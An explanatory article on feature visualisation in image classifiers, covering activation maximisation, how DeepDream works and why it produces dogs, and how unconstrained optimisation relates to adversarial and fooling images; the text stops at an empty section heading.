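# DeepDream and feature visualisation: what optimised images show about a neural network, and where they mislead

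## What does it mean to compute the image a unit prefers?

Feature visualisation is a technique for studying neural networks, mainly those that classify images. A researcher picks one part of a trained network, searches for the image that makes this part respond most strongly, and examines that image for evidence of what the part has learned to detect. The search is called activation maximisation and dates from 2009. Google's DeepDream made such images famous in 2015, and researchers have used them ever since to try to explain how vision networks work.

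Saying that part of a network "prefers" an image means only that it responds more strongly to that image than to others.

### Layers, neurons and channels

An image classifier is a function that takes in an image as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Most work on feature visualisation used a classifier called InceptionV1. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it under the name GoogLeNet. Its input is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. Its output is a probability for each of 1,000 classes, some as similar as "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog". The Google team trained it on about 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, the image collection used in the main classification contest of those years. An ensemble of seven such networks won the 2014 contest, with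 the right class missing from its top five for 6.67% of the test images.

InceptionV1 has 22 layers with adjustable weights between its input and output. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers, and each new number is the activation of one neuron. A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds the results; in this network it also replaces a negative sum with zero. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes its inputs from a small window, and the layer applies the same set of weights, called a filter, at every position of the image. All the neurons that share a filter form a channel. The layer mixed4a, about halfway up, has 512 channels on a grid of 14 × 14 positions, so it contains roughly 100,000 neurons but only 512 different filters. The last layer has one neuron per class. Here, "unit" means any part of a network whose response is a single number, whether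 a neuron, a channel averaged over its positions, or a class output.

During training, a program feeds a photograph into the network, compares the output with the label, uses calculus to work out how the error would change if each weight changed a little, and adjusts every weight accordingly. Activation maximisation uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the pixels of an image while the weights stay fixed at their trained values.

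### The search

Write f(x) for the activation of the chosen unit when the input is the image x. The problem is then to find

x* = argmax f(x),

the image at which f is largest. Trying out all images is hopeless, so the usual method is gradient ascent. The gradient ∂f/∂x holds one number for every pixel value, and each number gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that value went up slightly. The program begins with random noise, moves the whole image a small step along the gradient, and repeats:

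x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

Researchers choose the step size η by trial and error. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field, write that optimisation usually stops when the activation reaches a target or after a fixed number of steps. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, used 1,000 steps for every image.

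A simple example of the search uses a unit with two inputs, weights 3 and 4, and no non-linearity, so that f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Doubling the input doubles the activation, so there is no best input unless we limit its size. If we allow only inputs of length 1, then (1, 0) gives an activation of 3 and (0, 1) gives 4. The best input is (0.6, 0.8), which gives 5 and is the weight vector (3, 4) scaled to length 1. Gradient ascent finds this input because the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so each step adds a multiple of the weight vector. Starting at (1, 0) with a step size of 0.1, and rescaling to length 1 after each step, the activation rises from 3 to 4.04, then to 4.56, and approaches 5.

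A linear unit prefers its own weight pattern, so one can print the weights as a picture without any search. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, note that this holds for the first layer of a real network, where the sum that feeds a unit is a linear function of the pixels. It does not hold from the second layer on. Suppose a second-layer unit adds up first-layer outputs, each of which has passed through an S-shaped curve. Its gradient is a mixture of the first-layer filters, in which each filter's contribution is proportional to the steepness of its curve at the current image. A filter whose curve is flat there contributes nothing. Because the mixture changes with the image, no single weight pattern can represent the unit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, similarly note that a linear formula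 approximates a deep network's class score only near a given image.

Non-linearity can also give a unit's activation more than one peak. Suppose the activation is x₁ when x₁ is positive and −2x₁ when it is negative, again with inputs of length 1. Gradient ascent that starts with x₁ above zero climbs to (1, 0) and stops there with an activation of 1, although (−1, 0) would give 2. Because it only moves uphill, gradient ascent finds a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve, and it doesn't show whether a much better image exists elsewhere.

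### The first experiments

Erhan's group mainly set out to test how much this matters in practice. They used two kinds of network that learn from images without labels, a deep belief net and a stacked denoising autoencoder (which learns to restore corrupted images), each with three layers. The data sets were 2.5 million distorted handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, and 100,000 patches of natural photographs, each 12 × 12 pixels. The search began with random pixel values and, after every step, rescaled the image to the average length of the real examples. This was the only constraint, so pixel values could leave the range found in real images. When Erhan and colleagues tried forcing the digit images to stay within that range, the results got worse.

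They ran each search from nine random starting points. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with nearly equal activations. They called this surprising because a third-layer unit's response can in general have many peaks. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units and found that it mostly excited the unit it came from. Some third-layer patterns from the digit networks looked like pseudo-digits. In the autoencoder trained on photographs, some higher-layer units responded to corners.

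With patches of 20 × 20 pixels, searches from different random starts no longer converged on a single result, which Erhan and colleagues attributed to the greater complexity of the images. Even when searches do converge, this is weak evidence that a unit has only one preferred input. Nguyen and colleagues report that searches in much larger networks also tend to end in similar images, and they treat this as a defect of the method. One unit in such a network responds to both human faces and lion faces, but repeated searches may keep producing only one of the two.

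In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011), published two years after the first report, Le, Ranzato and colleagues applied the idea to a unit that appeared to detect faces. They computed the input of length 1 that activated the unit most strongly and compared it with the 48 test images that drew the strongest responses. The computed image and the test images all looked like faces. Because the network had learned without labels, they had first needed a separate set of annotated images to find the unit.

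A network trained on labels removes that step, because each class has its own output. Simonyan and colleagues took advantage of this when they brought the method to an ImageNet classifier. With S(x) for the score of the chosen class, they searched for

x* = argmax [ S(x) − λ‖x‖² ],

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ sets how heavily large values count against the image. A penalty thus replaces the fixed length. For the linear unit above the two come to much the same thing: the penalised optimum is the weight vector divided by 2λ, which is (0.6, 0.8) for λ = 2.5 and (6, 8) for λ = 0.25. The direction stays the same and λ decides the length. The search started from a blank image of zeros, and afterwards they added back the average training image, which the network's inputs had subtracted. The results were recognisable as the intended classes, though in an odd way, with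 several aspects of a class's appearance combined in a single picture.

The formula is still in use. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) applies it unchanged to federated learning, in which many parties train one model without pooling their data. The paper uses the maximum score the search reaches as a rough measure of how well a model has learned a class, and treats the image as a by-product.

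### What one can maximise

A class output is one choice of f, and the meaning of the picture depends on which f is chosen. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which set the standard for later work on InceptionV1, lists five options.

| Target | f(x) | Question behind the choice |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | The activation at one position in one channel | Which pattern excites this neuron at this spot? |
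| A channel | The activations of one channel, summed or averaged over all positions | Which pattern excites this filter, wherever it occurs? |
| A whole layer | The sum of all squared activations in the layer | Which image makes the layer as a whole respond strongly? |
| A class score before the softmax | The activation of one class output | What counts as evidence for this class? |
| A class probability after the softmax | The score relative to all other scores | What makes this class likelier than its rivals? |

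Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* show channels, which are a practical choice because there are few enough for a person to look through. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Learned Features* points out that networks often contain millions of neurons, whereas InceptionV1 has a little over 5,000 channels in its nine main convolutional blocks. DeepDream used a whole layer as its target.

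The optimisation can also minimise a unit's activation. In Molnar's chapter, wheels produce the highest activation of one neuron in the layer mixed4d, and something that seems to have eyes produces the lowest. Another possible target is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, since this too yields a single number for each image. *Probing the Probes* (2025) maximises activation along directions that stand for human concepts such as "boat" and "horse". *SALVE* (2025) does the same for the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

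### Scores or probabilities

The last two rows of the table look almost interchangeable, but the pictures differ in quality. The softmax turns class scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If two classes both score 2, each has a probability of 0.5. Raising the first score to 5 increases its probability to 0.95, but so does lowering the second score to −1. A search that maximises the probability of "goose" can therefore succeed by removing evidence for the other 999 classes, without adding anything goose-like.

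Simonyan and colleagues chose the raw score for this reason. They also tried the probability and got images that were "not visually prominent", which they took as confirmation. In 2025, Zhu and Cangelosi repeated the argument for three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another.

Suppression of rival classes may not explain why raw scores give better pictures than probabilities. Olah and colleagues, who also got better pictures from raw scores, suggest that the softmax might instead be hard to optimise through. This is plausible because the gradient of a class probability contains the probability itself as a factor. If 1,000 classes start out equally probable, that factor is 0.001 and the search barely moves. Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes the factor but leaves the best image the same,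 and the search can still gain by suppressing rival classes. If suppression were the whole problem, the logarithm should not help. Nguyen and colleagues report that it works well, which supports the optimisation explanation. But Olah and colleagues tried a closely related reformulation and saw no improvement over plain probabilities, so the practice of maximising raw scores is much better established than the reason it works.

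Maximising raw scores also has a drawback, because an image can score highly for a class without being specific to it. An image that maximises the score for "hartebeest", an African antelope, will probably also activate the output for "impala", and according to Nguyen and colleagues the impala activation can even be higher. Such an image shows what the hartebeest output responds to, but it may not show what distinguishes a hartebeest.

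### Why not look at photographs?

An obvious alternative to optimising an image is to run a large collection of photographs through the network, keep those that activate the unit most, and see what they have in common. These photographs are called dataset examples.

Erhan and colleagues first considered collecting the examples that activate a unit most strongly, and saw three difficulties: how many examples to keep, how to combine them, and how to tell which part of each one caused the response. The third is the most serious. *Learned Features* gives the example of a channel whose top photographs all show a dog with a tennis ball. The channel may respond to dogs, to tennis balls or to both, and more photographs from the same source will not settle the question if dogs and balls keep appearing together. Nguyen and colleagues add that the collection may also lack the most informative images.

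Olah and colleagues claim that optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes", and the linear unit shows how. Give it a third input with weight zero, so that its weights are (3, 4, 0), and suppose that in every photograph the third input is high whenever the first is. The photographs that activate the unit most will then all have a high third input. But the search ends at (0.6, 0.8, 0), because raising the third value does not increase the activation and uses up some of the permitted length.

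The survey by Nguyen and colleagues includes a full-scale example. They searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got images of branches and trees with no birds. This suggested that the network could produce the caption without a bird. To test this, they took a real photograph that the network had captioned correctly, erased the bird with Photoshop, and ran the network on it again. The caption still mentioned a bird, which confirmed the hypothesis. No number of photographs of birds on branches could have exposed the error, because the caption was right for all of them.

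Researchers still need photographs. Optimisation usually produces one extreme image, while a collection of photographs can show what excites a unit strongly, moderately or hardly at all. Olah and colleagues use dataset examples to check what they infer from their optimised images. Later experiments tested whether people learn more from the optimised images. The argument about causes also applies in full only to a search that is free to choose any pixels, and such a search mostly produces noise. To get recognisable pictures, researchers have to favour images that resemble photographs, and Olah and colleagues concede that strong constraints of this sort bring back the risk of misleading correlations. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly warns that hand-designed constraints may add biases from outside the network.

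## How did DeepDream work, and why did it put animals in the clouds?

In 2015, six years after the first experiments with activation maximisation, Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka at Google ran this kind of search on photographs, with a whole layer of the network as the target. Their blog post *Inceptionism*, published on 18 June 2015, showed skies full of half-formed animals and rocks that had turned into buildings. They named the technique after Inception, the family of networks that includes InceptionV1.

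According to Miller's profile of Mordvintsev, *DeepDream*, the idea came to him in the early hours of 18 May 2015, when he was awake at home in Zurich and began writing code. His job at Google was to keep spam and pornography out of search results, and he worked on vision networks in the time the company lets engineers spend on other projects. His first test image was the cat from a photograph of a cat and a beagle. After several passes, the cat had extra eyes on its head and haunches and dog-like features all over its body. He put several such pictures on an internal website, and they soon spread through the company.

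After the June post, programmers and artists asked for details. A second post on 1 July, *DeepDream* by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), came with the code and an invitation to share results under the tag #deepdream.

Many people used DeepDream. Rhizome, a digital art organisation, joked about an "artistic renaissance" on social media a week later. For *Deepdream prototypes*, Kogan (2015) made animations by zooming into the output and switching between layers. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* (Hertzmann, 2020) counts DeepDream among the few algorithms that started the new interest in AI art. *Sensory Optimization* (Evans, 2019) argues that human artists may do something similar when they shape an object to affect human object recognition. Psychologists have also used DeepDream imagery to simulate psychedelic experience, and some reported that people's decisions were less automatic afterwards.

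### From photograph to picture

The released notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, takes the second half of its title from the software library it runs on. It describes the method as gradient ascent with a few tricks. With the default settings, the program works as follows:

1. It makes three smaller copies of the photograph, each 1.4 times smaller than the one before. The notebook's example, a picture of a cloudy sky, is 1,024 pixels wide, so the copies are about 731, 522 and 373 pixels wide. The program starts with the smallest.
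2. It shifts the picture by a random distance of up to 32 pixels in each direction, which discourages noise. Whatever leaves the picture on one side comes back on the other.
3. It runs the picture through the network as far as the chosen layer. The default is inception_4c, in the middle of InceptionV1.
4. It computes how the sum of the squared activations in that layer would change with each pixel value.
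5. It moves the pixel values along this gradient, by 1.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 255, and undoes the shift.
6. After ten such steps it subtracts the small photograph from the result, which leaves only the details that the search has added. It enlarges these details, adds them to the next larger copy, and continues from step 2 until it has finished the full-size picture.

DeepDream takes ten steps at each of four image sizes, or 40 in all, whereas Zhu and Cangelosi used 1,000 for each of their images. The ten steps at each size can change the pixel values by at most 15 on average. The photograph remains recognisable because the search starts from it and stops early, not because of a penalty for large pixel values, which the formula of Simonyan and colleagues includes and DeepDream's does not. A typical DeepDream picture therefore shows an early stage of the optimisation and may be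 far from any maximum.

InceptionV1's convolutional layers can process pictures larger than those it was trained on, but the picture's size affects how much of it an animal fills. A dog's head 100 pixels wide takes up about 27% of the width of the smallest copy, but only 10% of the full-size picture's. Heads that appear in the smallest copy grow with each enlargement and end up as large creatures, while later rounds add small ones around and inside them.

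### Why existing patterns grow

Write aᵢ for the activation of neuron i in the chosen layer. The program in effect maximises

F(x) = ½ Σ aᵢ²,

and the gradient of this target with respect to the pixels is

∂F/∂x = Σ aᵢ ∂aᵢ/∂x.

DeepDream weights each neuron's gradient, ∂aᵢ/∂x, by the neuron's activation, so a neuron at 4 gets four times the weight of a neuron at 1, and a neuron at 0 gets none. If the target were the plain sum of the activations, all active neurons would have equal weight. The notebook implements this weighting in one line of code, which copies the layer's activations into the place where the library reads the gradient of the target.

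The notebook calls its target the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. The square root and the factor ½ make no difference here, because they only change the length of the gradient and the program rescales every step.

Suppose a patch of cloud activates a channel for bird heads at 4 and a channel for dog snouts at 1. The two patterns partly conflict, so raising one activation by 1 lowers the other by 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring the rescaling, the first step raises the bird channel by 0.1 × (4 − 0.5) = 0.35, to 4.35, and changes the snout channel by 0.1 × (1 − 2) = −0.1, to 0.9. After three steps the activations are about 5.2 and 0.6. On the sixth step the bird channel reaches about 6.8 and the snout channel drops to zero, after which the snout pattern no longer influences the picture.

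Mordvintsev and colleagues summed up the procedure as telling the network, "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" A cloud that looks slightly like a bird weakly activates bird-related channels. The next step makes the cloud more bird-like, which raises those activations and gives them more influence over the following step. After enough repetitions, a detailed bird appears in the sky.

McCaig, DiPaola and Gabora (2016), in *Deep Convolutional Networks as Models of Generalization and Blending Within Visual Creativity*, also observed that a layer favouring circles and arcs tended to place them where the photograph already had an arc, such as the curve around a person's eye. In long runs, however, every region ended up with some strongly activating pattern, even where the photograph had contained nothing like it. The patterns rarely overlapped or interrupted one another, which they attribute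 to the target, since neighbouring patterns that do not disturb each other give a higher total.

### Starting from noise

The notebook also contains a loop that feeds the procedure its own output. The program runs the whole procedure, crops the result to the middle 95% of its width and height, enlarges it to the original size, and repeats these steps 100 times. After 14 rounds, the frame covers less than half the width of the original sky. The last frame corresponds to a patch of the photograph only about six pixels wide, so the procedure generated nearly everything visible in it.

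Because so little of the starting image survives, the process works just as well from random noise. The June post includes pictures made from noise, which Mordvintsev and colleagues call purely the result of the neural network. This is slightly overstated, since the choice of layer, the picture sizes and the zoom also affect the result, but the objects in these pictures cannot come from a photograph. Some patterns appear much more often than others, which the notebook compares to basins of attraction, regions from which every path leads to the same end point.

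### Strokes and objects

The patterns that grow depend on the layer. In the June post, lower layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, while higher layers produced complex shapes and sometimes whole objects. The notebook shows the same contrast with the sky picture. A layer in the earlier block inception_3b brings out edges and textures, making the picture resemble an impressionist painting.

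One reason is how much of the image a neuron depends on. If every layer used 3 × 3 filters, a neuron in the first layer would depend on 3 × 3 pixels, one in the second on 5 × 5 and one in the third on 7 × 7. An area of 7 × 7 pixels has room for an edge or a bit of texture, but hardly for a recognisable face. These areas grow faster in InceptionV1 because the network also reduces the grid as it goes. At the default layer, a 224 × 224 pixel image has become a grid of 14 × 14 positions, so neighbouring neurons are 16 pixels apart in the image.

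Another reason is that higher layers combine what the layers below them have computed. Size alone is not enough, since a neuron that depends on a large area could still respond to something simple. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe a progression from edges and corners to components such as a door or a leaf, and then to entire buildings or trees. So when DeepDream amplifies a high layer, it amplifies combinations that already resemble parts of objects.

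### Why so many dogs?

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that in 2012 the organisers of the ImageNet contest replaced 90 of its 1,000 classes with dog breeds, to test whether programs could tell very similar things apart. The list then contained 120 breeds, or 118 according to Miller, which is about 12% of the classes on either count. If the dog classes were of average size, about 150,000 of the training photographs showed dogs.

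Hertzmann thinks the network produces dogs mainly because so many of its training images contained them. But 88% of the classes were not dogs, and Hertzmann points out that household objects also have many classes yet appear less often in DeepDream pictures. He suggests this is because household objects look so different from one another. All birds have eyes and beaks, whereas a soccer ball, a saxophone and an umbrella have little in common.

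His point about birds applies even more to 120 breeds of dog. They share snouts, ears and eyes, and a network can tell the breeds apart only if it responds to small differences in such parts. McCaig and colleagues therefore argue that much of the network's capacity went into detecting dog faces and parts of dogs. This fits well with DeepDream's target, which adds up all the channels in a layer, so a pattern that activates many channels at once can raise the total more than a pattern that activates only one. The number of dog breeds in the training task probably mattered as much as the number of dog images.

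It may also explain why the pictures contain so many faces. Rhizome quotes a team from the 2012 contest that built its dog-breed classifier around heads, because a dog's body changes shape too much to detect reliably. The team designed its head detector by hand, but a network trained on the same photographs could well learn to rely on heads too.

If the training data determine what appears in the images, a network trained on different data should produce different subjects. Google generated its pictures from noise with a network trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs compiled by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Evans describes arches and windows as typical of that network's output. McCaig and colleagues used a network trained on pictures of cars, and car parts appeared in its images.

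These comparisons are good evidence that the training data matter, but each one changes the whole training set. A narrower test of the dog explanation would be to retrain InceptionV1 on the 2011 class list, which lacked the 90 added breeds, and run DeepDream on the same photographs.

The starting picture also has some influence. In the June post, horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. The notebook lets the user supply a second picture as a guide. The program then compares each position in the layer with all the positions in the guide picture, finds the best match and pushes the activations towards it. When McCaig and colleagues used a bee as the guide for a human face, they got yellow fuzz, dark eyes and dangling legs, but also a dog's face, so the guide had not removed the influence of the training data.

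### What a DeepDream picture can tell

A DeepDream picture exaggerates what one layer responds to in one photograph. Mordvintsev and colleagues write that it gives a "qualitative sense" of how abstract the layer's features are. The pictures support that modest claim, since lower layers tend to produce strokes and higher layers tend to produce objects.

The picture does not show what any single channel detects. The default layer has 512 channels, which for the notebook's sky picture contain more than a million neurons, all contributing to the same sum. A dog's face in a cloud may come from one channel that responds to dog faces or from separate channels for eyes, noses and fur, and the picture would look much the same either way.

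It is also hard to conclude anything from what a DeepDream image lacks. McCaig and colleagues note that DeepDream displays the shapes and textures that gradient ascent reaches most easily, rather than the full range that a layer can encode. They call this a "layer bias". The layer might contain a channel that responds reliably to umbrellas, but if nothing in the sky activates it even weakly, umbrellas may never appear.

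Studying a single unit requires maximising that unit alone. The June post also includes examples of this, in which the target is a class output.

### The dumbbells

For these pictures, Mordvintsev and colleagues started from random noise and maximised the network's score for one class at a time. They required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs, because the search did not work very well otherwise. The pictures for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The researchers concluded that the network had failed to separate the dumbbell from the person lifting it, and guessed that it might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm.

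This guess about the training data would be easy to check. No class in the contest's training set has more than 1,300 photographs, so one person could look through all the dumbbell photographs and count how many show an arm. The post does not report such a count. A single photograph of a dumbbell without an arm would disprove "never", although most of the photographs might still show arms.

The optimised picture doesn't show how much the network relies on arms to recognise a dumbbell. An arm alone might be enough for the network to classify an image as a dumbbell, or it might raise the score only slightly, so that the network still needs the dumbbell itself. The picture could look the same in both cases, because the search adds anything that raises the score, however little. The constraint on neighbouring pixels might also have favoured large smooth shapes such as arms. Finding out would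 require testing the network on photographs of arms without dumbbells and of dumbbells without arms, or erasing the arm from a photograph to see whether the classification changes. Nguyen and colleagues ran the last of these tests with the bird on the branch.

Later researchers ran such tests on many ImageNet classes. They call a cue spurious if it tends to accompany an object without being part of it. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023) treats such a cue as harmful if it is enough to make a classifier predict the class when the object is absent. The test used 75 photographs for each of 100 classes. Each photograph showed the suspected cue without the object, and two people had to agree on every one. In a smaller check, the classifier labelled seven of ten pictures of American flags without a flagpole as "flagpole". Dumbbells are among the 100 classes, although an earlier method had found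 no spurious cue for them.

One can also disturb the suspected cue and leave the object intact. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) describes adding random noise to the region containing the cue. For some classes, even a small amount of noise reduced accuracy considerably.

*SpurLens* (2025) looked for spurious cues in five newer models that process both images and text. The researchers used the language model GPT-4 to propose 32 possible cues for each class, then measured how much recognition differed between images with and without each cue. For dumbbells, the largest gap was 12.7 percentage points, for a fitness tracker in one of the models. In the other four, the strongest cue was a kettlebell, a yoga block or floor tiles. People wear fitness trackers on their wrists, so the tracker might stand in for an arm, but it might equally indicate that the photograph shows a gym. The study did not test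 the model in the June post, for which the role of the arm remains a guess.

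## Why does unrestricted optimisation produce noise, and is the noise meaningless?

For the dumbbell pictures, Mordvintsev and colleagues had to force neighbouring pixels to resemble each other. Without such a constraint, gradient ascent usually produces an image resembling coloured television static, even though the chosen unit responds to it strongly. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues compare the result to an optical illusion for the network. They report that even a carefully chosen step size does not prevent the static. A long optimisation run reveals part of what the unit detects, but static still dominates the image.

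The noise consists mostly of high-frequency patterns, in which brightness or colour jumps from one pixel to the next. In photographs, such jumps occur mainly at the edges of objects.

### Checkerboards in the gradient

Part of the noise comes from the way convolutional networks shrink the image. A layer with a stride of 2 applies its filter only at every second position, which halves the width and height of the grid. If the filter is three pixels wide, the first window along a row covers pixels 1 to 3, the next covers 3 to 5 and the third covers 5 to 7, so pixel 3 lies in two windows and pixel 4 in only one. If all the weights are equal and every window matters equally to the unit, the gradient at pixel 3 is twice as large as at pixel 4. In two dimensions, a pixel lies in one, two or four windows, and the gradient forms a fine checkerboard even when the image is blank. InceptionV1's first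 layer has filters 7 pixels wide and a stride of 2, so a pixel away from the border lies in 9, 12 or 16 windows.

Pooling has a similar effect. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small window. Slightly changing any other value doesn't change the output, so the other values get zero gradient and the window's whole gradient goes to the position of the largest one.

Every step of the search adds these patterns to the image. Olah and colleagues consider the patterns an important part of the explanation for the noise, but write that they do not fully understand why it forms.

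### Many tiny changes add up

The sheer number of pixels matters too. Consider a linear unit with one weight for each of InceptionV1's 150,528 input values. Some weights are positive and some negative, and their average size is 0.01. Now raise every value that has a positive weight by 0.01, and lower every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds only about 0.0001 to the activation, but together they add

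150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 15.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, which people can hardly see. For a visible object covering 1% of the image, a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, to have the same effect, every value in the patch would have to change by 1, from black to white or the reverse. The activation rises by 15 either way, so the target doesn't favour the object over the faint pattern.

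The faint pattern looks like noise because it follows the signs of the weights, which need not form any shape, but it is far from random. If each value moved up or down at random, most contributions would cancel out and the activation would typically change by only 0.04, nearly 400 times less than with this pattern.

A deep network is not linear, but most of InceptionV1's neurons either pass on the weighted sum of their inputs or output zero. As long as few of them switch between the two, the network responds almost linearly to small changes.

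### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that faint patterns can also change how a network classifies a photograph. They looked for the smallest change r to a photograph x that makes the network assign x + r to a given wrong class, with all pixel values between 0 and 1. They called the resulting images adversarial examples. Because the exact solution is hard to compute, they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's error with the wrong class as the target.

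They altered a varied set of photographs so that AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, labelled them all as ostriches, though to people the photographs look unchanged. The average distortion over 64 such examples was about 0.0065, or less than two brightness steps. The search succeeded for every image they tried on all the networks they studied, including the one in which Le and colleagues had found a face unit.

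Feature visualisations and adversarial examples are both made by maximising the activation of a unit. *Learned Features* points out that they differ in the starting image, which is often random noise for a visualisation and a photograph for an adversarial example. An unrestricted visualisation therefore tends to fill with the same kind of pattern that makes an adversarial example work.

Experiments with handwritten digits confirmed that these patterns are not random. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 made one small network misclassify every digit, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors.

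Some adversarial examples also misled networks other than the one they were made for. The rate ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks, and this happened even between networks trained on separate sets of digits. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that adversarial examples arise mainly because networks behave almost linearly, and that this also explains why the examples mislead other networks.

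### Fooling images

Adversarial examples still look like photographs. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) instead searched for images that people cannot recognise but that a classifier assigns to a class with near certainty. They tested AlexNet and LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits.

Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best image found so far for each class. In every round, the program picks one of these images, changes it at random and runs it through the network. If the new image gets a higher confidence for some class than that class's current best, it replaces that image. In one version, the program changed pixels independently, which produced static. In another, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced patterns with symmetry and repetition.

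| Classifier | Kind of image | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Static | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | Regular patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Static | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Regular patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Static was much less successful on ImageNet, but it still reached a confidence of at least 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. Gradient ascent using the method of Simonyan and colleagues, but with class probabilities as the target, also produced mostly unrecognisable images with a confidence of 99.99%.

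Checkerboard gradients cannot have produced the evolved static, because an evolutionary algorithm never computes a gradient. They may influence which noise gradient ascent finds, but the network also responds to static made without gradients.

The regular patterns often contained some features of the target class. The image for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the evolutionary algorithm only has to produce features that distinguish a class, not everything that makes up a typical member. Many images also transferred between networks. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights agreed on the most likely class for 64% of the images. AlexNet and InceptionV1, which have different designs, agreed on about 20%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

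One possible remedy is to train the network on fooling images, labelled as a separate class. This did not help with digits. After 15 rounds of retraining, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, but evolutionary search still found new ones that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. Retraining helped more with ImageNet, where a single round with 9,000 fooling images reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%.

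The network's apparent success on ImageNet probably came from learning to recognise the style of the image generator. Nguyen and colleagues gave it 70 pictures that people had bred with the same kind of generator, choosing the ones that looked like real objects. The network classified 45 of them as fooling images.

### Artefact or evidence?

Olah and colleagues treat the noise as an artefact. They think the search finds ways to activate a unit that do not occur in real life, and that researchers have to suppress these to learn how the network handles photographs. Nguyen and colleagues' preferred explanation for their fooling images supports this view. A classifier divides the space of all possible images among its classes, but photographs occupy only a tiny part of that space. An image can therefore lie deep inside the region for "lion" and still be far from any photograph of a lion. The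 network's response to such an image may have no bearing on how it handles photographs.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) disagree. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they argue that photographs contain faint patterns that people cannot see but that help predict the class, and that networks learn to use them.

Their definition uses two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and a feature g that assigns a number to each image. The feature is useful if the average of y·g(x) is above zero. Suppose the average is 0.5. If the worst possible small change to each image lowers y·g(x) by 0.1, the average is still 0.4, and the feature is robust. If it lowers y·g(x) by 0.8, the average becomes −0.3, so the feature points to the wrong class and is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training favours both kinds of feature equally because it never applies the worst possible change.

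To test whether non-robust features exist in real data, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They changed each photograph slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", although people would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

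A stricter version of the experiment gave every image in a class the same wrong label, so every dog was labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible content would then get almost every normal photograph wrong. The trained network got 43.7% of them right, so the faint changes must have carried information about the real classes.

Ilyas and colleagues apply this to feature visualisation. If networks rely on patterns that people cannot see, methods that make the pictures look natural "actually hide" part of what the network has learned. They conclude that an explanation of such a network cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people.

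Critics have narrowed the claim in several ways:

- Gabriel Goh found that some visible features had leaked into the version with random labels, and could account for a small part of its accuracy.
- Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify normal photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights.
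- *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small parts of visible ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.
- *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are really useful, on the grounds that a network should then be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes, but their experiment shows that at least some of the apparent noise carries information about the classes.

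It is less clear how much of this carries over to feature visualisation. The experiment made small changes to photographs and targeted class outputs. A visualisation often starts from noise, moves far from any photograph and may target a unit in the middle of the network. Its static could contain both predictive patterns and patterns that only reflect the network's blind spots, and the picture alone does not show how much of each is present.

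### Networks trained to resist small changes

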